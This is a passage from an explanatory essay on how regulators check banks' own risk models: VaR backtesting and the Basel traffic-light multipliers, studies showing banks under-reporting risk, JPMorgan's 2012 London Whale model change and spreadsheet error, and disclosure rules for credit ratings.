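The multipliers are also a weaker deterrent than they look. Suppose trading results follow a bell curve, and a bank understates its VaR by about 12%, which raises its true exception rate from 1% to 2%. If supervisors always apply the multipliers in the table, the bank's average multiplier is 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank. But because the multiplier applies to a smaller VaR, the bank holds about 4% less capital on average than it would by reporting honestly. A bank with a true exception rate of 5% would be in the red zone about 80% of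 the time and would still hold about 9% less, because the multiplier is capped at 4. Much of the deterrence therefore has to come from the supervisor's power to forbid the model altogether.

### Rare failures and short records

No threshold removes these errors, because a year contains too few exceptions. Telling an exception rate of 1% from one of 2%, with a 5% chance of a mistake in each direction, takes about 1,650 trading days. That is more than six years, during which the bank will have changed its positions many times and probably its model too.

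Even a year without exceptions does not quite establish the 1% exception rate that the bank promised. By the formula for error-free trials in the previous section, 250 days without an exception give a 95% upper limit of 1.2% on the rate. Lower failure rates are even harder to verify. If a firm promises at most one failure in 1,000 trials and the true rate is five times that, 250 trials will contain no failures 29% of the time.

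The Basel Committee knew that the test was weak and dealt with this partly by shifting the burden of proof to the bank. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound or accept the higher multiplier. It must document and explain every exception, and the Committee sorted the possible explanations by how much they should worry a supervisor. A calculation that divides by 250 instead of 225 is a serious fault. An unexpected burst of volatility may be bad luck, since nearly all models can miss one. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, with a narrow allowance for cases where a sudden change in markets produces many exceptions for a single reason.

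Banks do incur the penalty. According to *Last orders at the VAR*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, BNP Paribas had eight exceptions and a multiplier of 3.75 after a rough fourth quarter. The article adds that the consequences should not be overstated, because US market risk requirements have several other components.

### Too cautious, then not cautious enough

The binomial calculation treats each day as independent, but the banks' records show that exceptions cluster. In *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) compared daily VaR with trading results at six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. A correct model would have about five exceptions in 500 days, but only one bank had more than three. At four of the banks, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss it was supposed to estimate.

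Almost all the exceptions came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and they were large. At two banks, the average amount by which losses exceeded VaR was about as large as the average VaR. Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a second forecast using only each bank's past profits and losses, with no information about its current holdings. They used GARCH, a standard statistical method that raises its estimate of volatility when recent results have been volatile. When markets deteriorated, the GARCH VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%.

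The financial crisis repeated this on a larger scale. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five large US banks from the early 2000s onward. Before June 2007, most had exception rates near zero. After that, three had rates of 2.7% to 4%, and the other two had rates of 5% and 10%. A 10% rate means 25 exceptions in 250 days, and the red zone starts at ten.

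Over the whole period, though, the exception rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%. An auditor who checked only the long-run average would have passed them, although almost every exception fell in the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' VaR took months to adjust to market conditions. The banks used between one and five years of past data and updated it with an average lag of about a month, so data from the calm years kept VaR low.

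At the two worst banks, the average VaR during the crisis was at most 30% of the loss it should have matched. Multiplying it by 3 would have raised it to at most 90% of that loss, leaving no margin for anything else.

Some of the earlier caution was only apparent, because the banks' reported results included fees and other income that VaR does not cover, and this income hid some trading losses. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that fees could mask problems with a model, and later rules required banks to exclude them. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), the published version of the study, extends the data past the crisis and finds that the banks' VaR became too cautious again.

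### Evidence of gaming

Slow models would explain all this without any dishonesty. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, looked for signs that banks also chose low numbers when they stood to gain. A bank short of equity (its shareholders' stake) reduces the capital it must hold today by reporting a low VaR. Any penalty comes later, when raising money may be easier.

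The main sample covers 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. The design relies on the fact that a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its exceptions should stay at one day in 100. More frequent exceptions therefore suggest a problem with the reported VaR, not simply riskier trading.

With about 63 trading days in a quarter, a correct model has 0.63 exceptions on average. The banks' overall average was below that, at 0.54, but it rose from 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009, then fell to 0.15 in 2010–2013. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself at other times and with the other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter.

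One innocent explanation is that banks badly prepared for the crisis lost equity and had failing models at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank just below it has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a bank just above it has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below. Exceptions cluster, so some difference is expected, but it is hard to see why model quality would fall so sharply exactly where the penalty starts.

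The evidence is indirect because it shows a pattern across banks, not a decision at any one of them. The researchers suggest that the choice of volatility estimates is a likely mechanism, because reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely when a bank's equity was low. If they are right, the coverage gap depends partly on the bank's own finances and widens when a failure would do the most damage.

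Loans provide a stronger comparison, because several banks can assess the same borrower. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks with approved models base the capital required for a loan on their own estimate of the borrower's chance of default within a year. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. Banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but a lower estimate reduced the capital requirement only for loans under the new rules.

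*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' default estimates for the same firm in the same year. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not, which reduced the capital requirement on a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, so their loan officers seem to have known about risks that the official estimates left out. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the required capital on these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

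The study found that the error was concentrated in newly issued loans and was larger under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. It found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Behn and colleagues compare the pattern in new loans to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A reviewer who validates a model on data from before the incentive existed may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

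### The case for internal models

The alternative to a bank's own model is a fixed weight for each broad class of asset, but fixed weights give banks a reason to favour riskier borrowers within each class. Suppose a regulator requires $8 of capital for every $100 lent to any company. A loan with a 0.2% chance of default then needs as much capital as one with a 2% chance, while the riskier loan pays more interest. Behn and colleagues acknowledge that the old rules distorted lending in this way. They found that banks using their own models did shift lending towards firms with low estimated risk, as the reform intended, but the estimates for those firms were the most understated.

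The case is stronger for trading, because positions change every day and often offset each other, and a fixed weight for each position can miss much of this. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* reports the argument that a bank able to prove its model accurate should face a multiplier of one, but notes that the multiplier is also meant to cover long or severe losses.

The data give the defenders some support. O'Brien and Szerszen found that, at three of their five banks, VaR helped predict the size of the next day's profit or loss even during the crisis. It did so better than their GARCH alternative, probably because the banks knew their current positions. So a bank's VaR can rank days correctly by risk while being much too low on all of them. A supervisor could reasonably rely on the ranking but not the level, which is roughly what applying a multiplier does.

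### Expected shortfall and approval by desk

When the Basel Committee redesigned the market rules after the crisis, it replaced 99% VaR as the basis for capital with 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days. In the 500-day example, this is the average of the worst 12 or 13 days, so it is much higher if the four worst days cost $400 million each than if they cost $11 million each. For a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. Expected shortfall is higher mainly when extreme losses are worse than a bell curve implies.

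The drawback of expected shortfall is that it depends on the days about which the bank has the least data. When O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it from the banks' results, it was reasonably accurate before the crisis but understated the average size of exceptions during the crisis. The Committee still uses VaR for backtesting.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the tests that now decide which of a bank's trading desks, such as the group of traders who deal in government bonds, may use a model. A desk must switch from its model to the standard formula if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in twelve months.

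These limits are lenient. A desk whose true exception rate is 4%, four times the 1% implied by its 99% VaR, has 12 exceptions or fewer in about 80% of years. The traffic-light test continues to apply to the bank as a whole, with multipliers that now run from 1.5 to 2.0, so the largest penalty is still an increase of one third.

The profit-and-loss attribution test is better because it does not depend on rare losses. Each day, the bank revalues the previous evening's positions twice, once with the systems that produce its reported profits and once with the risk model. If the model includes everything important, the two results should be close. Over 250 days, a desk is in the green zone if the rank correlation between them is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. The desk loses permission to use its model if the correlation is below 0.70 or the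 gap is above 0.12.

A desk might trade options, whose prices depend on expected volatility as well as share prices, using a risk model that leaves volatility out. While volatility barely changes, the desk may go years without an exception. The attribution test can expose the omission in an ordinary month, because small daily changes in volatility affect the reported profits but not the profits the model calculates. The test uses all 250 days, whereas backtesting depends on the two or three days with exceptions. In the terms of the first section, the test gives a regulator some evidence about β, the chance that the system analysed differs in an important way from the one in use, but it cannot show that the future will resemble the past.

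Some risk factors have too little price data for a bank to model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* contains principles for identifying these "non-modellable" risk factors, and banks must hold separate capital against them. A bank may ask to disregard an exception that such a factor caused, but only if the separate capital charge is larger than the whole loss. In the Committee's example, a desk loses €1.5 million on a day when its VaR is €1 million. If the separate charge is €0.8 million, the bank cannot disregard the exception, even though the charge and the VaR together exceed the loss.

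The Committee also counts a day as an exception if a bank cannot produce its VaR or its profit figure for that day, so banks cannot escape the test by leaving out figures.

### The US proposal of March 2026

On March 19, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC proposed their version of these rules, after a first attempt in July 2023. They would end the use of internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and failed processes. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* says banks could still use models for market risk, where frequent data allow them to calibrate the models well. This distinction fits the evidence available, since a trading desk produces 250 results a year, while a borrower produces only one, default or no default, perhaps several years after the bank made its estimate.

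Under the terms described in Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's memorandum, the full framework would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity. The market-risk part would also cover other banks with large trading operations. Banks would use the standard formula by default. A trading desk could use its own model only with prior approval and only while it passed quarterly tests. It would lose that permission immediately if it failed the backtest, but for the first three years a poor result in the attribution test would have no automatic consequence. Three years is a long time to suspend the automatic consequences of the more informative test, even if banks need some of that time to prepare their systems.

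According to the same memorandum, requirements for the highest-quality capital would fall by 2.4% overall at banks covered by the full framework, but rise by 9.2% for trading-related business. The agencies took comments until June 18.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for the derivatives industry, called the proposal a constructive step but wants changes. Using data from the eight largest and most interconnected US banks, ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that capital for market risk would rise by about 89% if every desk used the standard formula, and by about 30% with the current model approvals. ISDA argues that requirements out of line with actual risk would make it more expensive for companies to raise money and to hedge.

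The banks that produced the estimates would benefit from lower requirements, and they compared the proposal with today's capital, which may itself be too low. The estimates are more reliable as evidence about incentives. By ISDA's figures, using the standard formula for everything would require about 45% more capital than using a mixture of models and the formula. The capital that these banks save through model approval gives them a strong reason both to build good models and to get weak ones approved.

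Mondaq notes that the agencies also rejected the international "output floor" for market risk, which stops a bank's modelled requirement from falling too far below the standard one. Without a floor, more depends on the desk-level tests. The rules are not yet final. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finish them, and that Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, had told lawmakers that finishing them would help banks plan their capital.

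## JPMorgan's 2012 change of risk model

Begley, Behn and their colleagues infer gaming from patterns across many loans or banks. At JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, the decisions themselves are on record. In January 2012 the bank changed the VaR model for a portfolio that was over its risk limit, and the reported risk fell by about half. The portfolio later lost about $6.2 billion.

A task force of the bank's managers published its report in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March. The two reports agree on most of the facts about the model but explain them differently.

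### A limit and a way under it

The losses occurred in the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invests deposits that the bank has not lent out. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D* (Metrick, 2019) notes that the CIO managed $350 billion, almost double the bank's equity, yet senior managers scrutinised it less than the businesses that served clients. A team in London ran the CIO's portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

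In late 2011 the bank told the CIO to reduce the capital that its positions required. Selling the derivatives would have meant accepting losses, so the traders tried to offset the old positions by adding new ones. According to the Senate report, the portfolio's net size, measured by the debt its contracts referred to, grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. Bruno Iksil placed many of the trades, and other traders called him the London Whale because the bets were big enough to move the market.

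JPMorgan limited the CIO's one-day VaR at 95% confidence to $95 million. At that confidence level, losses should exceed the VaR on about one trading day in 20. In mid-January the CIO exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved an increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Managers expected to have a new model for the CIO by then, and an internal estimate suggested that it would lower the CIO's VaR by 44%.

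The bank was therefore counting on the new figure before its reviewers had approved the model that produced it. They approved it on January 30. The new model cut the CIO's VaR for January 27 from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach ended without the traders selling anything.

### What the new model assumed

The old model estimated each position's gain or loss by multiplying its sensitivity by past moves in credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from riskier borrowers. This straight-line method works poorly for tranches, contracts that cover only one slice of the losses on a group of companies. The first few defaults barely change the value of a tranche that pays only once losses pass 10%, but later defaults change it a lot. The new model recalculated each contract's full value under each past market move, using hazard rates (the chances of default implied by market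 prices) and the correlations between companies. It was better in principle, and new capital rules also gave the bank a reason to update its method.

The new model still assumed that future price moves would resemble past ones and that the recorded prices were real. Many tranches traded so rarely that the spreadsheets held the same price for several days in a row, which the model treated as a lack of volatility. Like most VaR models, it also assumed that the bank's own trading did not affect prices. This was a poor assumption because the trader, nicknamed the London Whale, held positions large enough to move the market.

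The best-known error was in the arithmetic. The modeller wanted to measure the relative change in a rate from one day to the next:

> relative change = (new rate − old rate) / average of the two rates

The spreadsheet divided the difference between the two rates by their sum instead of their average. Suppose a hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The difference is 0.2 and the average is 2.1, so the relative change should be 9.5%. The sum is 4.2, so the spreadsheet gives 4.8%.

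The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halves every change and therefore the measured volatility. The error is hard to notice on a chart because the wrong series rises and falls on the same days as the right one. But a reviewer who calculated one change by hand and compared it with the spreadsheet's result would have found it.

The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the task force's conclusion that the error "likely had the effect of muting volatility by a factor of two". VaR also halved, but the error may not account for the whole fall. The task force could not tell how much the error had lowered VaR, because it may not have affected every instrument and its effect on correlations would have offset some of the reduction. The change of method and the stale prices may also explain part of the fall. Campbell (2016) goes further than the task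 force in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, writing that the error led to a significant understatement of trading risk.

### The review and its conditions

The task force found that a trader in the CIO, the business whose risk the model measured, believed the old model overstated risk and told a quantitative specialist in London to develop a replacement. The specialist reported to that trader, had never built a VaR model, and had asked for more support than the bank provided.

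The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the CIO, assessed the model mainly by examining its method and test results that the CIO supplied. The bank did little backtesting before approval. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, drawing on the report's appendix, describes how staff ran the calculation through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data from one to the next. The reviewers saw this process and called it error-prone, but approved the model on condition that the CIO automate the calculation.

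The CIO never automated the process, and neither the reviewers nor the CIO's own risk managers checked whether it had. The task force added that the reviewers had no basis for believing the CIO could do so on the agreed timetable. After approval, the specialist who had built the model also ran it. Staff kept changing the formulas and code with few controls, and when someone found a mistake, they treated it as a one-off and did not look for others.

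The reviewers had approved a written method and a promise to automate it, but the daily figure came from a set of spreadsheets that kept changing. The automated system that the approval required did not exist, so β, the chance that the system in use differs from the approved one, was effectively 1, which makes the failure bound from the first section useless however good the written method was.

The bank left the condition as an item on an action plan, and the approval stayed in force when nobody carried it out. An approval that lapsed on a fixed date unless the CIO showed the group a working automated system would have dealt with this directly. A regulator who reads "approved, subject to conditions" should ask what happens to the approval if a deadline is missed.

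The errors came to light only after the losses had grown. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) says the bank discovered problems with the implementation in early May and went back to the old model.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued guidance on model risk less than ten months before the approval. Its three requirements for effective challenge closely fit the case.

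The traders benefited from a lower VaR because it let them keep their positions and add more. The person who built and ran the model worked for them. On January 23, a week before the approval, the trader in charge told the modeller by email to "keep the pressure on" the bank's model reviewers. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work as a result, and thought they may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

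The same traders could also influence any backtest, because they supplied the prices used to calculate the CIO's daily profits and losses. The Senate report describes how they stopped valuing positions near the middle of the market's price range and began using more favourable prices within it. By mid-March, the difference between the two valuations had reached $432 million. A model can therefore pass a backtest either because its forecasts are good or because someone has understated the losses.

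The modeller's inexperience with VaR is the clearest evidence of a lack of competence. The reviewers had the expertise to recognise that a manual process was error-prone, but they mistakenly treated this as an administrative problem to fix later rather than a reason to doubt the VaR figure. The task force also concluded that the CIO's risk managers lacked the staff and structure needed for such a complex portfolio.

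**Influence.** The Model Review Group had considerable formal influence, because the CIO could not use the model without its approval. But it used that authority only once and had no further part in how the CIO ran the model. The CIO's own risk managers mostly deferred to the business they were supposed to restrain. The Model Review Group sat outside the trading business, which made it independent in the sense that US agencies now emphasise, but this did not protect it from pressure or make it follow up.

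### The other alarms

Correct arithmetic would not have made the portfolio safe. *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (Treasury & Risk, 2012) reports that when JPMorgan recalculated the first quarter with the old model, the CIO's VaR averaged $129 million and was $186 million at the end of March. On April 10, the first trading day after the press revealed the size of the positions, the portfolio lost about $400 million, more than twice the higher figure. Once hedge funds and rival banks knew what JPMorgan held, they could profit by moving prices against it, and neither model covered such days.

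The bank also had other measures, and most of them gave a warning. The Senate report describes the responses:

| Measure | Reading in early 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | $132 million on January 27, against a CIO limit of $95 million | Higher temporary limit for the bank, then a new model |
| Loss if credit spreads rise by 0.01 percentage points | Over its limit by 100% in January, 270% in early February and more than 1,000% in mid-April | CIO staff called the measure outdated |
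| Possible loss over a year in very bad conditions | $6.3 billion by early March | A CIO risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage" |
| Loss if credit spreads widen by a tenth | Over its limit on March 22 | The head of the CIO halted trading the next day |

The $6.3 billion estimate came within about 2% of the eventual loss. This was partly luck, since the measure describes an extreme year and was not a forecast. But the managers had no good reason to dismiss it without an investigation, particularly when they had readily accepted a VaR figure that fell by half overnight. The CIO breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times from January to April, according to the Senate report.

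*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) similarly reports that the traders and their managers disregarded several measures besides VaR during the quarter. This suggests that inaction did more damage than the model. The CIO's staff explained away correct warnings, so they might have explained away a correct VaR too.

The model still mattered, because the VaR breach had reached the chief executive, while the CIO dealt with many of the other breaches itself. Under the old model, the CIO would have finished the quarter at almost twice its VaR limit, and senior managers would have had to keep approving higher limits or order the traders to cut their positions. Under the new model, they didn't have to do either just as the portfolio was growing fastest. Treasury & Risk reported the view that the changes may have allowed or encouraged the traders to take bigger positions. That seems plausible,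 though nobody can say how much smaller the loss would otherwise have been.

### The bank's account and the Senate's

The task force placed the main responsibility on the traders who designed and carried out the strategy, and then on the CIO managers who failed to control them. It called the approval and implementation of the model inadequate, one of several weaknesses it found in oversight. The Senate investigators saw the new model as a way to lower the reported risk, part of a pattern in which the CIO responded to high readings by raising limits, disputing measures and changing models, without reducing the risk itself.

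The January emails support the Senate's view of the motive, because they show that the business was in a hurry to get a lower VaR while it was over its limit. But they do not show that anyone planted the spreadsheet error, and the modeller's inexperience and the manual process are enough to explain it. People at a bank can want a lower figure, sincerely believe the old one was too high, and stop looking for mistakes once they have the lower one.

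The task force was not independent of the people it judged. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called it an "inside job" and noted that its views on the role of Dimon, the chief executive, matched his own. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the regulatory filing that accompanied the report, says a committee of the board conducted its own review with separate advisers and agreed with the substance of the findings. It also acknowledges that regulators might see the facts differently. The bank had replaced the responsible managers, recovered pay from those most directly involved, and cut Dimon's pay for 2012 by half, to $11.5 million. The report's harshest findings about the model go against the bank's interest, so they are easier to believe than its conclusions about Dimon.

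### What the supervisor and investors knew

The OCC supervised the bank, and its examiners had enough information to ask about the model. In its routine reports, JPMorgan disclosed the January breach and said that a new model would lower the CIO's VaR. According to the Senate report, the examiners did not ask why. They also did not follow up when the bank stopped sending some of its regular data on the CIO. After the press reports in April, they asked questions, accepted the bank's assurances and for a time considered the matter closed.

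The Federal Reserve missed chances too. Its inspector general, quoted by beSpacific, reported that staff at the New York Fed were unclear about what their continuous monitoring was supposed to produce. The supervisory teams depended heavily on a few key people, so knowledge of the bank could leave with them. The inspector general also found that Federal Reserve and OCC staff lacked a common understanding of how the Fed examined Edge Act corporations, the subsidiaries through which US banks do business abroad.

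An examiner could have challenged the new model without understanding tranches. The bank had two VaR figures for the same positions on the same day, and one was twice the other. Asking the bank to explain the difference contract by contract, before accepting the lower figure, would have tested the part of the calculation that nobody had checked.

In January 2013, both agencies imposed consent orders, which are binding agreements to correct problems. That September, JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to settle cases brought by the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

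Investors had even less information. On April 13, 2012, JPMorgan reported an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter, about the same as in the previous quarter. It didn't mention that it had changed the model, so a reader would have concluded that the risk was steady. On May 10 the bank restored the old model's figure of $129 million, and Dimon called the new model "inadequate". A year later, the bank announced another formula for the portfolio, at least the fourth since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. This time it disclosed the change and said that the effect on average VaR was insignificant.

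## Credit ratings and the duty to disclose the assumptions behind them

JPMorgan's investors saw a single VaR figure and could not tell that the bank had changed the assumptions behind it. Buyers of mortgage securities before 2008 often had even less information, because they relied on a grade of one to three letters. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch sell these grades, which describe how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. By mid-2007, 37,000 US securities built from pools of loans and other debts had the top grade, AAA, and many of them were safe only if house prices kept rising. US law now requires the agencies to disclose the assumptions that matter most to each rating. Their disclosure form is a useful starting point for AI certificates, although it has clear weaknesses.

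### How risky loans become a safe security

A bank can sell its mortgages to a separate company that exists only to hold them. The company pays for them by issuing securities in layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the junior tranche absorbs the losses first, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches below it are wiped out.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A company that owns both can issue two $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If p is the chance that a bond defaults and ρ is the correlation between the two defaults, then:

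> Pr(senior tranche fails) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The senior tranche fails 1% of the time if the bonds default independently (ρ = 0) and 2.8% of the time if their correlation is 0.2. If they always default together (ρ = 1), it fails 10% of the time, so it is no safer than the bonds themselves.

Larger pools strengthen the effect. With three independent bonds and three tranches, the tranches fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time, so two-thirds of the money is in tranches that are safer than any of the bonds. Banks could also repeat the process. The junior tranche of the two-bond pool fails 19% of the time, but combining two such tranches from separate pools produces a new senior tranche that fails 3.6% of the time. A security made this way from a pool of debts is called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and one made from the tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

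For mortgages, the correlation depends heavily on house prices, because a fall in prices leaves many borrowers at once owing more than their homes are worth. Suppose prices fall in one year out of ten, and each bond has a 5% chance of default in a year when prices rise and a 55% chance in a year when they fall, which averages 10%. Suppose also that within either kind of year, the two bonds default independently. The senior tranche then fails 0.25% of the time when prices rise, about 30% of the time when they fall, and 3.25% of the time overall.

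An analyst whose records cover only years of rising house prices would see uncorrelated bonds that default 5% of the time, and would estimate the senior tranche's risk at 0.25%. That estimate is correct for those years, but the overall risk is 13 times as high. The top rating was therefore a conditional guarantee that the tranche would pay in full, with an uncertainty set that left out falling house prices.

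### How much a small error matters

Coval and colleagues also simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would repay half its value if it did. The correlation was 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. In each pool, a junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche took the next 6%, and a senior tranche took the rest. The senior tranche made up 88% of the pool and earned a AAA rating, although the bonds themselves were just below investment grade (AAA to BBB−, indicating low to moderate risk).

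The researchers then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the pool in the same way to make a CDO-squared. Its middle tranche also earned AAA, although it consisted entirely of securities with the lowest investment grade. The table shows how the ratings, without pluses and minuses, changed when the researchers varied one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Senior tranche of original CDO | Middle tranche of CDO-squared | Senior tranche of CDO-squared |
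|---|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation 0.4 instead of 0.2 | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation 0.6 | BBB | C | AAA |
| Default chance 7.5% instead of 5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default chance 10% | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| Default chance 12.5% | BBB | Below the scale | B |

The three AAA tranches differ in how much error they can withstand. When the default chance doubled to 10%, the original senior tranche lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff. Its grade fell because the top grades are so close together. On Fitch's figures, the ten investment grades cover default rates of 0.02% to 0.75% a year. The same change cost the middle tranche of the CDO-squared half its expected payoff. The simulation probably understates the risk of the CDO-squared, because Coval and colleagues assumed no correlation between pools, and a national fall in house prices would hit every pool at once.

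This mattered because CDOs made from other structured securities had become common, growing from 2.6% of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006, according to Moody's. Many contained subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, and lenders and investors had little history from which to estimate defaults on them. Coval and colleagues found that every important assumption was too favourable. Pools held mortgages from the same areas and years, which made defaults more correlated. Borrowers' credit quality had fallen, and forced sales reduced what lenders could recover.

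In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of all the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, including 14% of those that started at AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell below investment grade. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 fell from a high of about 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. Some bad ratings came from software errors rather than bad assumptions about the world. In May 2008, Moody's admitted that a bug in one of its models had mistakenly given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

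### What the letters left out

Issuers wanted structured securities rated on the same scale as company bonds, so that investors whose rules required high ratings could buy them. About 60% of structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of company bonds. An agency can rate one company's bond without assuming anything about how defaults are correlated, but a senior tranche's rating depends on that assumption. A buyer who saw only "AAA" could not tell whether the rating depended on it.

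The letter ratings also didn't show under what conditions a security would fail. Suppose one bank holds 100 securities, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year because of a separate natural disaster. It should expect about one failure a year. Another bank holds 100 senior tranches, each with the same 1% chance, but they fail only in a severe recession. It may see no failures for decades and then lose nearly everything in one year. A rating based on the chance of default would be the same for all 200 securities.

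Investors could sometimes learn the conditions by asking. In March 2007, an employee of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch on a conference call what drove its subprime ratings. According to First Pacific's chief executive, whose account Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch answered that the ratings depended on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said its model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% a year, in which case the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

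So by then, at least, Fitch's staff knew where the model stopped working, but the rating did not include that information. Many investors had no reason to ask for it, because they had left the analysis to the agencies.

Regulators had done much the same. In 1936, the OCC banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade, as Carrier Management (2013) recounts. Under later Basel rules, a bank needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. Better disclosure alone would not have changed the incentive to hold AAA securities, because a bank that had heard Fitch's answer would still have qualified for the lower capital requirement.

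The International Institute of Law and Finance's *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023), which a group of researchers and policy advisers sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes ratings as a "regulatory license". On this view, ratings are valuable mainly because rules require them, whether or not they are informative. Issuers also paid the agencies that rated their securities. An SEC investigation found a message in which an analyst worried that her agency's model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

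### The US form and the EU symbol

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, addressed both problems by directing federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their own rules and directing the SEC to require a disclosure form with each rating. The SEC adopted the form in 2014 as part of Rule 17g-7. The eCFR's *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*, the current online text of the rule, lists the form's items, including the version of the method, the main assumptions (with correlations for structured products), the risks that the rating excludes, the quality of the data, and who paid for the rating.

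Item 13 is the most relevant to conditional guarantees. The agency must name the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they were wrong, or all of them if it made fewer than five. It must also show the effect of each with specific examples. Under this item, the answer Fitch gave on a conference call would have to appear next to the rating. The person responsible for the rating must sign a statement that other business did not influence it. Ratings of foreign issuers are exempt if the securities will be sold only outside the United States.

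Under Item 13, the agency considers each assumption "without accounting for any other factor", but in 2007 several assumptions failed together. In the two-bond example with independent defaults, raising the default chance from 10% to 20% increases the senior tranche's risk from 1% to 4%. Raising only the correlation, from 0 to 0.5, increases it to 5.5%. Raising both increases it to 12%, more than the 8.5% obtained by adding the two separate increases to the original 1%.

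The item also doesn't require the agency to estimate how likely each assumption is to fail, which is the coverage gap. Item 11 partly fills this gap by requiring agencies to list factors "reasonably likely" to change the rating and to state how far the rating could move in different market conditions, though the agency decides which conditions are relevant.

The EU has a much simpler rule. According to *Article 10 Disclosure and presentation* from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, an agency must add a symbol to every structured-finance rating to distinguish it from other ratings. The usual symbol is "sf". Anyone who sees the rating also sees the symbol, which is an advantage over a form on a separate page. Coval and colleagues thought a similar US proposal was best seen as a warning label. But all three AAA tranches in the table above would carry the same symbol, even though one falls to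 BBB after a small error and the other two keep their grade.

### Do the disclosures work?

Three agencies, DBRS, Morningstar and S&P, predicted that the US form would produce boilerplate. In the release adopting the rule, the SEC replied that disclosures must be as specific to each rating as possible, in "plainly worded and succinct" language. It accepted that some text would be standard for a whole class of ratings and did not expect agencies to reveal confidential information.

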